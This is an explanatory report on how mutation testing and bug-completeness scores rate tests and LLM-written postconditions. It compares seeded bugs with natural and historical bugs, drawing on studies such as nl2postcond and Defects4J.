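# Natural and seeded bugs as a basis for scoring tests and specifications

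## What is a code-checking metric, and why does it need bugs?

A code-checking metric is a number that rates how well a set of tests, or a formal description of what a program should do, separates correct programs from incorrect ones. Researchers usually compute it by collecting programs that each contain a bug, checking each one against the tests or description, and reporting the share rejected. Software engineers have rated tests this way since the 1970s, under the name mutation testing (Papadakis, Kintis and colleagues, *Mutation Testing Advances*, 2017). More recently, researchers have used the same method to rate formal descriptions written by large language models (LLMs), which generate text or code from a prompt.

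An evaluator can get buggy programs by planting faults in a correct program, which is easy, or by collecting mistakes that people and language models made when writing code, which takes more work and yields fewer bugs. Most evaluators want the score on the collected mistakes but use the score on planted faults instead.

### Tests, oracles and specifications

A test runs a program on an input and checks the result. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, split a test into four parts: the input, the program under test, the output, and the test oracle, which decides whether the output is right. Their example is a function that should return true for leap years. Suppose a tester runs it on 1900 and gets false. False is the right answer because 1900, though divisible by 4, is also divisible by 100 and not by 400. The oracle has to contain that answer in some form. It is usually an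 assertion, a line of code that makes the test fail when some condition is not met.

Anyone can look up which years are leap years, but for most programs nobody has the right outputs in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Barr, Harman and colleagues observe in their 2015 survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, that testers in industry mostly have no formal specification and so must inspect the program's behaviour themselves.

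A specification is a precise, checkable statement of what a program should do on every input, whereas a single test covers only one. The most important kind here is the postcondition, which relates a function's inputs to its output and is true after every correct run. For a function that returns the largest number in a list, a postcondition could be "the result is an element of the list, and no element is larger". A precondition states which inputs the function has to handle, for instance "the list is not empty".

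A programmer can check a program against a postcondition in two ways. The first is to evaluate the postcondition whenever the program runs, like an assertion in a test. The second is to give both to a verifier, a tool that tries to prove that the program satisfies the postcondition on every input the precondition allows. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, take the second approach.

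### A check can be correct and worthless

A postcondition is correct if no correct program violates it, but correctness alone is not enough. The postcondition "true" is correct because it holds whatever a program returns, so it can't catch any bugs. *Spec-Harness* (2026) scores postconditions separately on accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones, and "true" gets 1.0 on the first and 0.0 on the second.

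Real failures are less obvious. The postcondition for the largest number in a list has two halves, and each is correct but too weak alone. If a programmer writes only "the result is in the list", a function that returns the smallest element passes. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) uses this example to explain partial postconditions. If the programmer writes only "no element is larger than the result", 100 passes for the list [3,1,4,1,5], as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpecRL*.

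Verification does not catch this, since the verifier compares the program with the specification and has no access to what the programmer wanted. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 Verus specifications that language models had written together with proofs, and that the verifier had accepted. Each specification was checked for triviality, run against a sample of right and wrong cases, and compared with a reference specification. Only 42.3% passed all three checks. That figure is somewhat harsh, because for 55.0% of the specifications that failed, the only evidence was that the verifier could not complete a proof of agreement with the reference, which does not establish a defect. The concrete cases give firmer evidence, and they alone rejected 23.6% of the accepted results. For 104 of the accepted results, the verifier could prove that the specification was empty,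 with a postcondition that is always true or a precondition that no input meets.

Test oracles have the same weakness. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of LLM-based oracles. Of these, 38 report weak or missing assertions, and 11 report oracles so strict that they reject correct behaviour. Only 13 inject faults to see whether the oracle catches them, while 52 compare it with an oracle that the researchers already trust.

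So an evaluator has to measure two properties separately: whether a check accepts correct programs, and how many incorrect ones it rejects. Barr and colleagues call an oracle "complete" if it accepts everything correct, whereas Huang and colleagues call a specification "complete" if it rejects everything incorrect. The words "correct" and "kill" avoid this clash. A test kills a buggy program if it passes on the correct program and fails on the buggy one. A postcondition kills a buggy program if it holds for the correct program and the buggy one violates it on at least one input. Measuring correctness takes only one correct program, but measuring how many buggy programs a check kills requires a supply of them.

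### Where the wrong programs come from

Ideally, the bugs would be the faults the program actually contains, but nobody has a list of those. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) gives this as the reason testing research needs a proxy. Evaluators draw on four sources of bugs.

The oldest kind of seeded bug is the operator mutant. A mutation operator is a fixed rule for a small code change, such as replacing + with − or == with !=. A tool applies the rule wherever it fits in the program and saves a separate copy of the program for each change. Papadakis et al. describe five such rules as the usual minimum: swap one comparison for another, swap logical connectors, swap arithmetic operators, apply the absolute value function to a value, and insert a unary operator such as a minus sign or a "not". The tool can generate many mutants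 because it doesn't need any information about the program's purpose. Just et al. generated 230,000 operator mutants from five Java programs.

Researchers can also tell a language model to write a fault, which is called an instructed bug. In *POSTCONDBENCH*, Zhang and Zhai (2026) blank out one line, such as a loop header, an "if" condition or a call to another function, and ask a model for a replacement that introduces a defect. Operator mutants and instructed bugs together are called seeded bugs.

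The other two sources are natural bugs, which are mistakes made while trying to write correct code. To get model bugs, an evaluator asks a language model to solve a programming task many times and keeps the attempts that fail the tests. Historical bugs are human programmers' mistakes, found in a project's version history. Just and colleagues looked for changes that developers had marked as bug fixes, took the code from immediately before and after each one, and removed unrelated edits by hand so that the two versions differed only by the fix. The same five Java programs that gave 230,000 operator mutants gave 357 historical bugs.

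The two families differ in the aim of whoever wrote the code. The same language model may produce either kind, depending on whether the prompt asks for a mistake or a solution. Papers often call all of these programs "mutants", which blurs this difference.

### From kills to a score

For tests the standard number is the mutation score, the share of non-equivalent mutants that a test suite kills:

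mutation score = killed mutants ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Lima, Rocha and colleagues (2021) planted 12,331 faults in the error-handling code of 27 Java libraries, and the libraries' own tests detected 68% of them (*Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries*).

The formula subtracts equivalent mutants, which give the same output as the original program on every input. No test can kill them, so counting them would unfairly lower a test suite's score. No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, so in practice someone inspects the surviving mutants or accepts some error in the score.

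Redundant mutants distort the mutation score the other way. A mutant is redundant if every check that kills a particular other mutant also kills it, so it adds to the count without adding information. Just and Schweiggert (2014), in *Higher Accuracy and Lower Run Time*, worked out which changes to a comparison are worth making. A tool can make seven mutants of a == b by replacing it with any of the five other comparisons or with the constants true and false. Tests that kill three of these (false, a <= b and a >= b) also kill the other four. In their study of ten Java programs totalling 410,000 lines, including the redundant mutants raised the mutation score of every test suite.

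Specifications have their own version of the score. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, call it the bug-completeness score: the share of a set of distinct buggy programs that a correct postcondition rejects. In symbols, for a postcondition *post*, a set *CM* of buggy programs and a set *T* of test inputs,

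score = |{*c* in *CM* : *post* is false for input *i* and output *c*(*i*), for some *i* in *T*}| ÷ |*CM*|

Every program in *CM* must behave differently from the correct program on at least one test input, and differently from every other program in *CM* on at least one. The first condition removes equivalent mutants and the second removes mutants that behave alike, so the evaluator has no undecidable question to settle. But a wrong program is left out if the test inputs never trigger its fault, no matter how serious the fault is.

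Instead of planting a bug in the program, Huang and colleagues run the correct function, alter its output, and count how many altered outputs the specification rejects. In their example, the function returns the largest number in a list. A specification that only requires that no element be larger than the result rejects one of four altered outputs, and one that also requires the result to be an element of the list rejects three. Zhang and Zhai's benchmark counts a set of postconditions as complete only if it is correct and catches every seeded bug for that function, an average of 26.6 bugs in Python and 21.9 in Java. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, produced complete sets for at most 17% of the Python functions and 43% of the Java ones. The benchmark contains no natural bugs, so these percentages measure only how the specifications perform against seeded ones.

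### One function, six mutants and a misreading

A small example shows what can go wrong. The task comes from HumanEval, a collection of short Python problems, by way of Endres and colleagues, who use it as a case of an ambiguous description: remove the numbers that have duplicates from a list. The programmer means that a number occurring more than once should vanish altogether. The correct function fits on one line:

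`[n for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1]`

It keeps a number if the list contains it exactly once. From [1,2,3,2,4] it returns [1,3,4], and from [5,5,5] it returns the empty list.

Now mutate it. Replacing == by each of the five other comparisons gives five mutants, and replacing the 1 by a 2 gives a sixth. Consider three postconditions, all of them correct:

- A: the result has no duplicates.
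- B: every element of the result occurs once in the input.
- C: every number that occurs once in the input is in the result.

| Program | Output for [1,2,3,2,4] | Output for [5,5,5] | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: `== 1` | [1,3,4] | [] | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| `!= 1` | [2,2] | [5,5,5] | kills | kills | kills |
| `> 1` | [2,2] | [5,5,5] | kills | kills | kills |
| `>= 1` | [1,2,3,2,4] | [5,5,5] | kills | kills | accepts |
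| `< 1` | [] | [] | accepts | accepts | kills |
| `<= 1` | [1,3,4] | [] | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| `== 2` | [2,2] | [] | kills | kills | kills |
| Natural bug: keep one copy of each | [1,2,3,4] | [5] | accepts | kills | accepts |

Every number in a list occurs at least once, so its count never falls below 1. The `<= 1` mutant is therefore equivalent to the original `== 1`, which leaves five mutants. For the same reason, `!= 1` and `> 1` behave alike on every list, so one is redundant.

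A and B each kill four of the five mutants, for a mutation score of 0.8. Both miss `< 1`, because that mutant always returns the empty list, which has no duplicates and no element that could violate B. The bug-completeness score counts the two identical mutants only once, so A and B each get three out of four. An evaluator using either score would rate A and B equally good.

The last row is an easy mistake to make. Asked to remove duplicates, many programmers would keep one copy of each number, and the wording of the task allows it. That program is wrong here, and none of the six mutations produces anything like it. A accepts it on both inputs, because keeping one copy of each number leaves no duplicates. B rejects it, because the result contains a 2 and the input contains two of them.

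Raising the score does not necessarily expose the misreading. A and C together kill all five mutants, for a score of 1.0, but the misreading passes both. B and C also score 1.0 together, and they catch it.

Seeded bugs are a better guide when the same function is checked with ordinary tests that compare the whole output with the right answer. The misreading and the mutant `>= 1` both fail on exactly those lists that contain a repeated number, so any such test that exposes one exposes the other. Researchers call this coupling. Just and colleagues define a complicated fault as coupled to a group of simple ones when no test can catch the whole group and still miss the complicated fault. Here the misreading is the complicated fault, and `>= 1` is the only simple one. Where most real bugs are coupled to mutants in this way, a high mutation score is good evidence that the tests catch real bugs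 too. The coupling does not hold for postcondition A, which checks only one property of the output. It rejects `>= 1` for returning a repeated 2 but accepts the misreading, although both programs are wrong on the same lists. Seeded bugs could therefore work well for rating tests with exact expected outputs and badly for rating partial specifications or tests with loose assertions.

A score's inflation is how much higher it is on one set of bugs than on the natural bugs that set stands for. A's inflation is 0.8 minus 0, and B's is negative. A single bug chosen to make the point doesn't show how common inflation is. Measuring that requires scoring the same checks on both kinds of bug and comparing the results. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) does this for language models that review hardware designs. It notes that benchmark builders usually inject single-operator changes into correct code, and it tests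 whether such mutants are as hard to catch as real bugs. For tests and specifications, A and B also raise the question of whether natural bugs would rank checks the same way seeded bugs do, including ties.

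## How much did a specification score fall when only natural bugs were counted?

The score fell by 0.08 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Endres and colleagues, who introduced the bug-completeness score, had three language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and StarChat, an open model with 16 billion parameters) write postconditions for short Python functions. They scored the postconditions on natural bugs alone and on a pool of natural and seeded bugs, and the score on natural bugs alone was lower in all twelve settings they tried. Newer models write much stronger postconditions, so the difference between the two scores is the part of these results that still matters.

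### Writing and checking the postconditions

The nl2postcond task is to turn an ordinary-language description of a function into a postcondition. The model gets the function's first line and its docstring, the comment that explains what the function is for, and must reply with an assert statement about the inputs and the return value. The base prompt asks for a postcondition, and the simple prompt asks for one that captures only some aspect of the function. Each comes with or without a correct solution for the model to look at, which makes four prompts in all. The simple prompt exists because models given the base prompt often tried to rewrite the whole function inside the assertion and got it wrong.

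The functions came from EvalPlus, which has the same 164 problems as HumanEval but far more tests, 775 per problem on average. Each model wrote ten postconditions for every problem and prompt, for a total of 19,680 across all models.

Before counting bugs, the researchers had to discard wrong postconditions. Let *r* be the correct solution to a problem and *T* its set of test inputs, which the model never sees. Then

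*post* is test-set correct if *post* is true for input *i* and output *r*(*i*), for every *i* in *T*.

A correct postcondition must hold for every legal input, which is usually impractical to prove. The researchers labelled 900 postconditions by hand and found that the tests had wrongly passed about 1.1% of them, all on one problem involving negative inputs. With the original HumanEval tests, 7% of GPT-4's apparent successes would have been false.

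In *Beyond Postconditions*, Richter and Wehrheim (2025) checked this more strictly by giving the nl2postcond prompt to GPT-5 and running the resulting postconditions through CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs that violate an assertion. On the tests, 86.6% of the postconditions were correct, but only 13.0% passed CrossHair's search. Most failures came from inputs that the function was never meant to handle. For example, one function returns the largest prime factor of a number that is greater than 1 and not prime, and CrossHair reported a violation for the number 1. The prompt had not asked for preconditions, so these failures mostly reflect missing preconditions rather than false claims about the output. They do not undermine the bug counts, which use only legal inputs.

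Endres and colleagues extend the bug-completeness score from a single postcondition to a set *P* of correct ones by counting every bug in *CM* that at least one of them kills:

score(*P*) = |{*c* in *CM* : some *post* in *P* kills *c*}| ÷ |*CM*|

A postcondition with a score of 1 is called "bug-complete". Only test-set correct postconditions are scored, so a model can score well even if it often writes incorrect ones. Without seeing a solution, GPT-4 wrote a correct postcondition 63% of the time with the base prompt and 77% with the simple prompt. But the correct ones from the simple prompt were much weaker, averaging 0.52 on the full pool of bugs, compared with 0.85 for the base prompt.

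### Making the bugs

Endres and colleagues rejected the standard way to fill *CM*, which is to apply mutation operators to the correct solution, for two reasons. An operator mutant differs from the correct program in only one or two places, so a set of them may contain no bugs that differ from it more. The set may also leave out subtle mistakes that people make when they write the function differently, for example with a `while` loop instead of a `for` loop or with different library functions.

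The duplicate-removing function from the previous section shows what they had in mind. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives a typical language-model answer to the same request:

`return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`

This is the misreading from that example, which keeps one copy of each number. It shares no comparison or count with the correct line, so swapping a single operator could not turn one into the other.

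The study's bugs all came from a language model, and none were operator mutants. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 for 200 solutions to each problem at a temperature of 0.9 (temperature sets how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words) and kept those that failed at least one test as natural bugs. For problems with few natural bugs, they created instructed bugs by asking GPT-3.5 for 200 more solutions and telling it to include an error in each.

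They then removed duplicates, so that no two remaining bugs failed the same set of tests. This left 4 to 233 bugs per problem, with a median of 55.

This filter is stricter than the researchers' own definition of distinct bugs, which requires only that two bugs give different outputs on some test. A function that always returns 0 and one that always returns −1 give different outputs, but if both fail every test, only one stays in the pool. The filter therefore removes many crude bugs. It also ignores how often a mistake occurs, so one that GPT-3.5 made in fifty attempts counts as much as one it made once. As a result, the natural score is the share of distinct mistakes that a postcondition catches, not the chance that it catches the model's next mistake. The researchers do not say which bug they kept when a natural and an instructed bug failed the same tests.

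### Two scores for the same postconditions

The table lists the average score of the correct postconditions in each setting, with every problem weighted equally. The last column is the difference between the two scores.

| Model | Prompt | Solution shown | Natural bugs | All bugs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | base | no | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 | base | yes | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
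| GPT-3.5 | simple | no | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5 | simple | yes | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4 | base | no | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4 | base | yes | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4 | simple | no | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4 | simple | yes | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| StarChat | base | no | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| StarChat | base | yes | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| StarChat | simple | no | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
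| StarChat | simple | yes | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

Scores fell by 0.04 to 0.13 when only natural bugs were counted. This is a small change for a strong set of postconditions, such as GPT-4's best, whose score fell from 0.85 to 0.81, or about 5%. StarChat's score with the base prompt and no solution fell by almost half, from 0.24 to 0.13.

A headline number can come from either column, so readers have to check which bugs it counts. Endres and colleagues write in their introduction that correct postconditions catch up to 81% of buggy programs on average, which is the score on natural bugs alone. The best average in their results section is 0.85, which is the score on all bugs.

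### Natural bugs against a mixture

The "all bugs" column includes the natural bugs, so the table compares natural bugs with a mixture of natural and instructed ones. Instructed bugs alone must have been easier to catch than the mixture, because the natural bugs pull the mixed score down. If the share of instructed bugs is the same for every problem, the size of the effect follows from simple algebra:

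instructed score − natural score = (mixed score − natural score) ÷ share of instructed bugs

If half the pool was instructed, the average difference of 0.08 becomes about 0.17. It becomes 0.11 if three quarters were, and 0.33 if only a quarter were. The researchers give the size of the combined pool but not of its two parts, so the real figure is unknown. For this set of postconditions and bugs, 0.08 is a lower bound on the inflation from seeded bugs.

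The researchers also did not test whether the difference is statistically significant. They ran paired t-tests on other questions, such as whether the simple prompt gives more correct postconditions (it does, p = 0.008) and whether showing the model a solution raises the bug-completeness score (by 5%, p = 0.06). Running the same kind of test on the twelve differences above would give t ≈ 8.8 and a very small p-value, but that would overstate the evidence because the rows are not independent. All twelve use the same bugs, and GPT-3.5 wrote all of them. If GPT-3.5 makes unusually crude errors when told to write a bug, that would affect every row.

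The consistency of the result across twelve rows is therefore good evidence about this pool of bugs but weaker evidence about seeded bugs in general. Another model might write seeded bugs that are harder to catch, or make natural mistakes that are easier to catch. The 164 problems are also short, self-contained Python exercises with clear docstrings, which Zhang and Zhai give as a reason for building a benchmark from real projects. They found that functions that depend on other code in the project are harder to specify. In Python, 3.5% of the postcondition sets that models wrote for such functions caught every bug, compared with 9.0% for functions that run on their own. But their benchmark contains only seeded bugs, so it can't show whether the difference between natural and seeded bugs grows or shrinks in larger programs.

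### Weak checks gained the most

Endres and colleagues also sorted the 900 postconditions by what they check. GPT-4 generated them from the simple prompt, with no solution shown. About a third combine several checks with "and", and each of these counts under every type it contains, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Type of check | Example | Share of postconditions | Natural bugs | All bugs |
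|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | the result is an integer | 47.4% | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Format | the text starts with "ab" | 11.2% | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Arithmetic bounds | the result is at least 0 | 30.8% | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Arithmetic equality | the first element is twice the input | 17.5% | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Container property | the result is longer than the input | 27.0% | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| One element | the first element is even | 12.6% | 0.39 | 0.53 |
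| Every element | every character is a letter | 8.3% | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Implication | if the text has no "A", the result is false | 12.7% | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Null | the result is not empty (`None`) | 4.4% | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The average score fell from 0.46 on all bugs to 0.32 on natural bugs alone. Type checks, the most common and weakest kind, lost nearly half their score. Checks on every element also lost nearly half, falling from 0.44 to 0.23. Arithmetic equality checks fell by only 0.07, to 0.82.

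A type check can kill a program only if the program returns the wrong type. Endres and colleagues suggest that such errors are rare in this dataset because the functions' first lines state the types. A model trying to solve the problem can follow those hints. The doubling suggests that GPT-3.5 returned the wrong type more often when it was trying to fail, though some of these postconditions contain other checks that may have killed the programs.

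Part of the pattern comes from the scale, since a check that already kills 82% of natural bugs can't double its score. The comparison reverses if one counts missed bugs instead. Equality checks miss 18% of natural bugs and 11% of all bugs, a ratio of 1.6, while type checks miss 86% and 73%, a ratio of 1.2. Both measures are valid, so strong checks are not immune to inflation, even though weak checks show the largest proportional increase in kills.

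### The case for keeping seeded bugs

Endres and colleagues concluded that a language model's natural bugs are harder for postconditions to catch than bugs it writes on request, and that these seeded bugs "may artificially inflate the metric". They still kept the seeded bugs because distinct natural bugs take more resources to produce, and because they thought adding seeded ones could make the metric more robust.

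If GPT-3.5 makes only three distinct mistakes on a problem, the score for that problem can be only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and one unusual bug changes it by a third. Even after 400 attempts, at least one problem had only four distinct bugs, natural and seeded combined. Adding seeded bugs makes the score less jumpy, but it also moves the score toward the value the seeded bugs would give alone, and adding more of them doesn't correct that. Reporting the score both with and without seeded bugs, as the paper does, avoids having to choose.

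Seeded bugs do less harm to the study's second measure, the share of correct postconditions that are bug-complete. This share was 35.1% for GPT-4 with the base prompt and no solution. A bug-complete postcondition must kill every bug in the pool, so adding easy bugs can only lower the share or leave it unchanged. Zhang and Zhai's measure is also all-or-nothing, and GPT-5's result on it fell from 0.2616 to 0.2551 when they raised the share of seeded bugs in use from 80% to 100%. If the pool has no natural bugs, however, an all-or-nothing score can be as inflated as any other.

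Other researchers have since reused the GPT-3.5 bugs as a single pool, without separating natural bugs from seeded ones. Zhang, Wang and Zhai (*SpecProbe*, 2025) gave newer models ten attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt accepted the correct solution and rejected every bug. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 each solved 64.0% of the problems, and GPT-4o solved 20.7%.

Richter and Wehrheim used the pool to compare two ways of detecting a violation. Among GPT-5's contracts (preconditions plus postconditions) that CrossHair had not faulted, 39.5% rejected every bug when run on inputs already known to trigger the bugs. When CrossHair had to find such inputs itself, the figure was 29.9%. CrossHair can miss violations that exist, so some of this gap is due to the tool rather than the contracts. Still, using known bug-triggering inputs is a second way for a bug-completeness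 score to overstate what a user would get, regardless of where the bugs came from.

Lahiri, who co-wrote the nl2postcond study, still considers realistic mistakes an open problem. He argues that when evaluators score a specification on altered outputs, those outputs have to resemble the errors that people and AI systems make.

### Historical bugs in Java

For the second part of the study, Endres and colleagues used bugs that human programmers had made. They took them from Defects4J, a collection of 835 historical bugs from 17 Java projects, with a buggy and a fixed version of the code for each. They could use 525 of the bugs, which involved 840 functions. GPT-4 and StarChat wrote ten postconditions per function with the simple prompt, once from the comments alone and once with the buggy code as well. A postcondition caught a bug if it passed all the tests on the fixed version and failed at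 least one on the buggy version.

Across both models and prompts, the postconditions caught 64 bugs, or 12.2%. GPT-4 alone caught 35 from the comments and 47 when it also saw the code. One of the 64 was in a function that wraps text to a given width. The function's comment gave the maximum number of characters per line, but a mistake in the padding made some lines too long. GPT-4 wrote a postcondition that no line could be longer than the width, and the buggy version violated it.

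The gap between 12.2% and the 0.40 to 0.81 that GPT-4 scored on natural bugs in Python can't be attributed to human mistakes being much harder to catch than a model's, because too much else changed. The Java functions are larger and depend on other code in their projects, and GPT-4's first attempt from the comments was correct only 32% of the time, compared with 77% in Python. Many of the Java bugs also concern exceptions, the errors a program raises on purpose, which nl2postcond postconditions do not cover. TOGA, an earlier neural tool that predicts both assertions and expected exceptions, caught 42 of the usable bugs, and only 5 of those were among the 64.

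The catch rate also depends heavily on the model and on what a postcondition can express. Zhang and colleagues let the model record values before the function runs, so that a postcondition can compare the state before and after. With this method, GPT-5.5 caught 233 of 726 Defects4J bugs (32.1%). GPT-4o caught 88 with this method and 57 with their reimplementation of the nl2postcond procedure. They could not compare their results with the original study bug by bug, because that study does not identify which bugs its results cover.

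Endres and colleagues did not plant any bugs in the Java functions, so their 12.2% cannot be compared with a score on seeded bugs. Measuring how much seeded bugs inflate a score requires a study that scores the same checks on historical human bugs and on mutants of the same code.

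## Can mutants stand in for the bugs that human programmers make?

Mutants can partly stand in for the bugs that human programmers make. In the best-known collection of these bugs, about three quarters are coupled to at least one mutant, meaning that the mutant gives a similar signal. A mutation score can help to rank test suites, but it is less reliable for predicting how many bugs a suite will catch, and a poor guide to whether the suite has caught any particular bug. This evidence comes from studies of tests, so it should be applied to specifications with caution. Coupling can fail when a check covers only one property of the output, as it did for postcondition A.

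### The assumptions behind mutation testing

A mutant contains one small change, whereas a programmer's mistake may run over several lines. Mutation testing bridges the difference with two assumptions.

In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues assume that whoever wrote the program was competent and had "a good understanding of the task". A wrong program would therefore be "close" to a correct one, differing from it only by a few small mistakes.

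The other is about tests. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) observed that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too, which they called the coupling effect. For example, if a programmer makes two slips in one function, a mutation tool produces each slip separately, and tests that catch each one alone will usually catch the pair.

Both assumptions can fail. The first does not cover the misreading that keeps one copy of each number, because that is good code for a different task. The second fails when two slips cancel out. For example, a loop that starts one step late and also stops one step late runs the right number of times, so a test that only counts the items processed would catch either slip alone but miss the two together.

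Even if both assumptions hold, mutants could be much easier to catch than real bugs, or much harder. Someone has to measure that.

### Equal averages in one C program

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared mutants with real bugs in Space, a C program of 5,905 lines from the European Space Agency. Space came with 38 real bugs, which people had found while testing and using it, and a pool of 13,585 tests. The researchers made mutants by replacing constants, replacing operators, negating the conditions of "if" and "while" statements, and deleting statements. This gave 11,379 mutants that compiled, which was too many to run, so they ran every tenth one. They treated any mutant that survived the whole pool as equivalent to the original program. Then they drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests each and recorded the share of mutants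 and the share of bugs that each suite caught.

On Space, mutants were no easier to catch than real bugs. The 5,000 test suites caught 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real bugs on average. This gap is statistically significant because there were so many suites, but it is too small to matter when judging a testing method.

Andrews and colleagues repeated the procedure on the Siemens suite, seven C programs of 137 to 513 lines. Ten people had planted bugs in these programs by hand, trying to make them realistic. In all seven programs, the tests caught a smaller share of the planted bugs than of the mutants, by 6 to 34 percentage points. In Replace, for example, they caught 67% of the planted bugs and 93% of the mutants. The researchers concluded that hand-planted bugs are harder to catch than real ones, so using them leads researchers to underestimate how well their tests catch real bugs.

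But the creators of the Siemens suite had filtered the planted bugs. They threw out every bug that 350 or more of their tests caught, about 38% of the original set, and another 18% that were too hard to catch. Andrews and colleagues mention this filtering as support for their conclusion, and it probably explains much of the gap. It also means that the finding applies to a collection with the easy bugs removed, and doesn't show that people who plant bugs tend to plant hard ones. A researcher could make mutants harder in the same way, as the paper suggests, by dropping those that many tests kill.

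Although the averages for Space were equal, individual suites caught between 65% and 82% of the mutants and between 53% and 97% of the real bugs. Some of the wider spread for bugs arises because there were only 38 of them, so each one changes a suite's catch rate by 2.6 percentage points. Still, two suites with the same mutation score could differ widely in the bugs they caught. In 2011, Namin and Kakarla used the same program and bugs with a different mutation tool, and found only a weak correlation between the two catch rates. This is compatible with the equal averages, because tests can catch mutants and bugs equally often on average even if the suites that do well on one do not do especially well on the other.

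### Three quarters of the bugs in Defects4J

A single program with 38 bugs can't support a general claim. Just and colleagues collected a much larger sample of 357 historical bugs, which became Defects4J. They started with 1,179 marked bug fixes and could compile the code for 836, reproduce the bug with a test for 437, and isolate the fix for 357.

This procedure selects only bugs that left a record in the project's history and make some test fail reliably. The developer had usually added or strengthened a test to expose the bug, so most are mistakes that the existing tests had missed. Mistakes that programmers corrected before committing the code never appear. Defects4J is therefore a sample of the human bugs that were committed to well-tested programs, which are arguably the kind an evaluator cares about most.

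Just and colleagues used the developers' new tests to look for coupling between bugs and mutants. For each bug, they took a test suite that did not expose it and counted how many mutants of the fixed code the suite killed. They then added the developers' test that exposes the bug and counted again. If the count rose, they regarded the bug as coupled to the additional mutants killed. The count rose for 262 of the 357 bugs (73%).

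Some of that rise occurs only because the new test runs code that no earlier test ran. Mutants in code that no test runs always survive, so the first test to reach that code tends to kill several. There were 480 pairs of suites, because more than one test exposed some of the bugs. In the 222 pairs where the new test ran additional statements, it killed extra mutants 94% of the time, and 28 on average. In the other 258 pairs, it killed extra mutants 59% of the time, and 2 on average. When a suite already runs all the relevant code, adding a test that catches a real bug may barely raise its mutation score.

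For the 95 bugs without a coupled mutant, Just and colleagues looked for the reason by hand.

| Reason | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tools have a suitable operator, but it is too narrow | 25 | The program looks for the first dot in a name when it should look for the last |
| The tools lack an operator that someone could add | 7 | The programmer forgot to convert special characters before putting text into a web page |
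| No obvious operator would produce a coupled mutant | 63 | The algorithm itself is wrong, and the developer had to modify or rewrite it |

Better tools could therefore produce mutants coupled to another 32 bugs, raising coupling from 73% to about 82%. Mutants cannot stand in for the remaining 63. Wrong algorithms account for 37 of these, but some of the others are very small mistakes. One program tested whether either of two numbers was zero by multiplying them and comparing the product with zero. The product of two nonzero numbers can also be zero if it does not fit the computer's number format. The correct line checks each number separately.

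### Killing the mutant but missing the bug

The 73% figure shows that a test that exposes a bug often kills some mutant too. Relying on a mutation score assumes the converse, that a test that kills the mutant also exposes the bug, but this is much rarer.

Suppose a calendar function is wrong only on 29 February, and a mutant of it is wrong on every day in February. Any test that exposes the bug kills the mutant, so the two are coupled. A test for 10 February also kills the mutant, but it misses the bug.

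Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and colleagues (2018) studied 1,692 real bugs in *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants* and estimated that only 2% of the mutants that tests can kill are "fault revealing", meaning that they lead a tester to tests that expose the bug. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) found in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* that fewer than 1% of mutants behave like the real bugs in their data. A mutation score gives every mutant equal weight, so hundreds of mutants unrelated to the bug can easily outweigh the few informative ones.

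### The dispute over suite size

Mutation scores might still be useful if suites that kill more mutants also tend to catch more bugs. To check this, Just and colleagues generated 35,141 suites with three tools that write tests automatically. For 194 bugs, some suites caught the bug and others missed it. For 182 of those bugs, the suites that caught the bug had significantly higher mutation scores, even when the researchers counted only mutants in code that both suites ran. The correlation between mutation score and catching bugs was usually moderate or strong. In four of the five programs, it was stronger than the correlation for statement coverage, the share of the program's statements that the tests run.

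Papadakis and colleagues objected that this analysis ignored the number of tests. A suite of 500 tests will usually kill more mutants and catch more bugs than a suite of 10, so the two counts would rise together even if killing mutants had nothing to do with catching bugs.

One study used 231 bugs from Defects4J and 70 from four C programs. For each bug, the researchers pooled the developers' tests with automatically generated ones and drew thousands of random suites from the pool. Mutation scores had a moderate to strong correlation with bug detection when suite size varied, but the correlation was weak or negligible among suites of the same size.

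In the same data, however, Papadakis and colleagues found that the suites with the highest mutation scores caught significantly more bugs than random suites of equal size. Both results make sense if the relationship between mutation score and bug detection is not linear. Thierry Titcheu Chekam and others had reported such a relationship in 2017, when they studied 61 real bugs in C programs and found that detection improved markedly only once mutation scores were already high. If raising the score from 30% to 60% reveals few more bugs and raising it from 90% to 100% reveals many more, a correlation over all suites will look weak, since most random suites fall in the range where a higher score barely improves detection.

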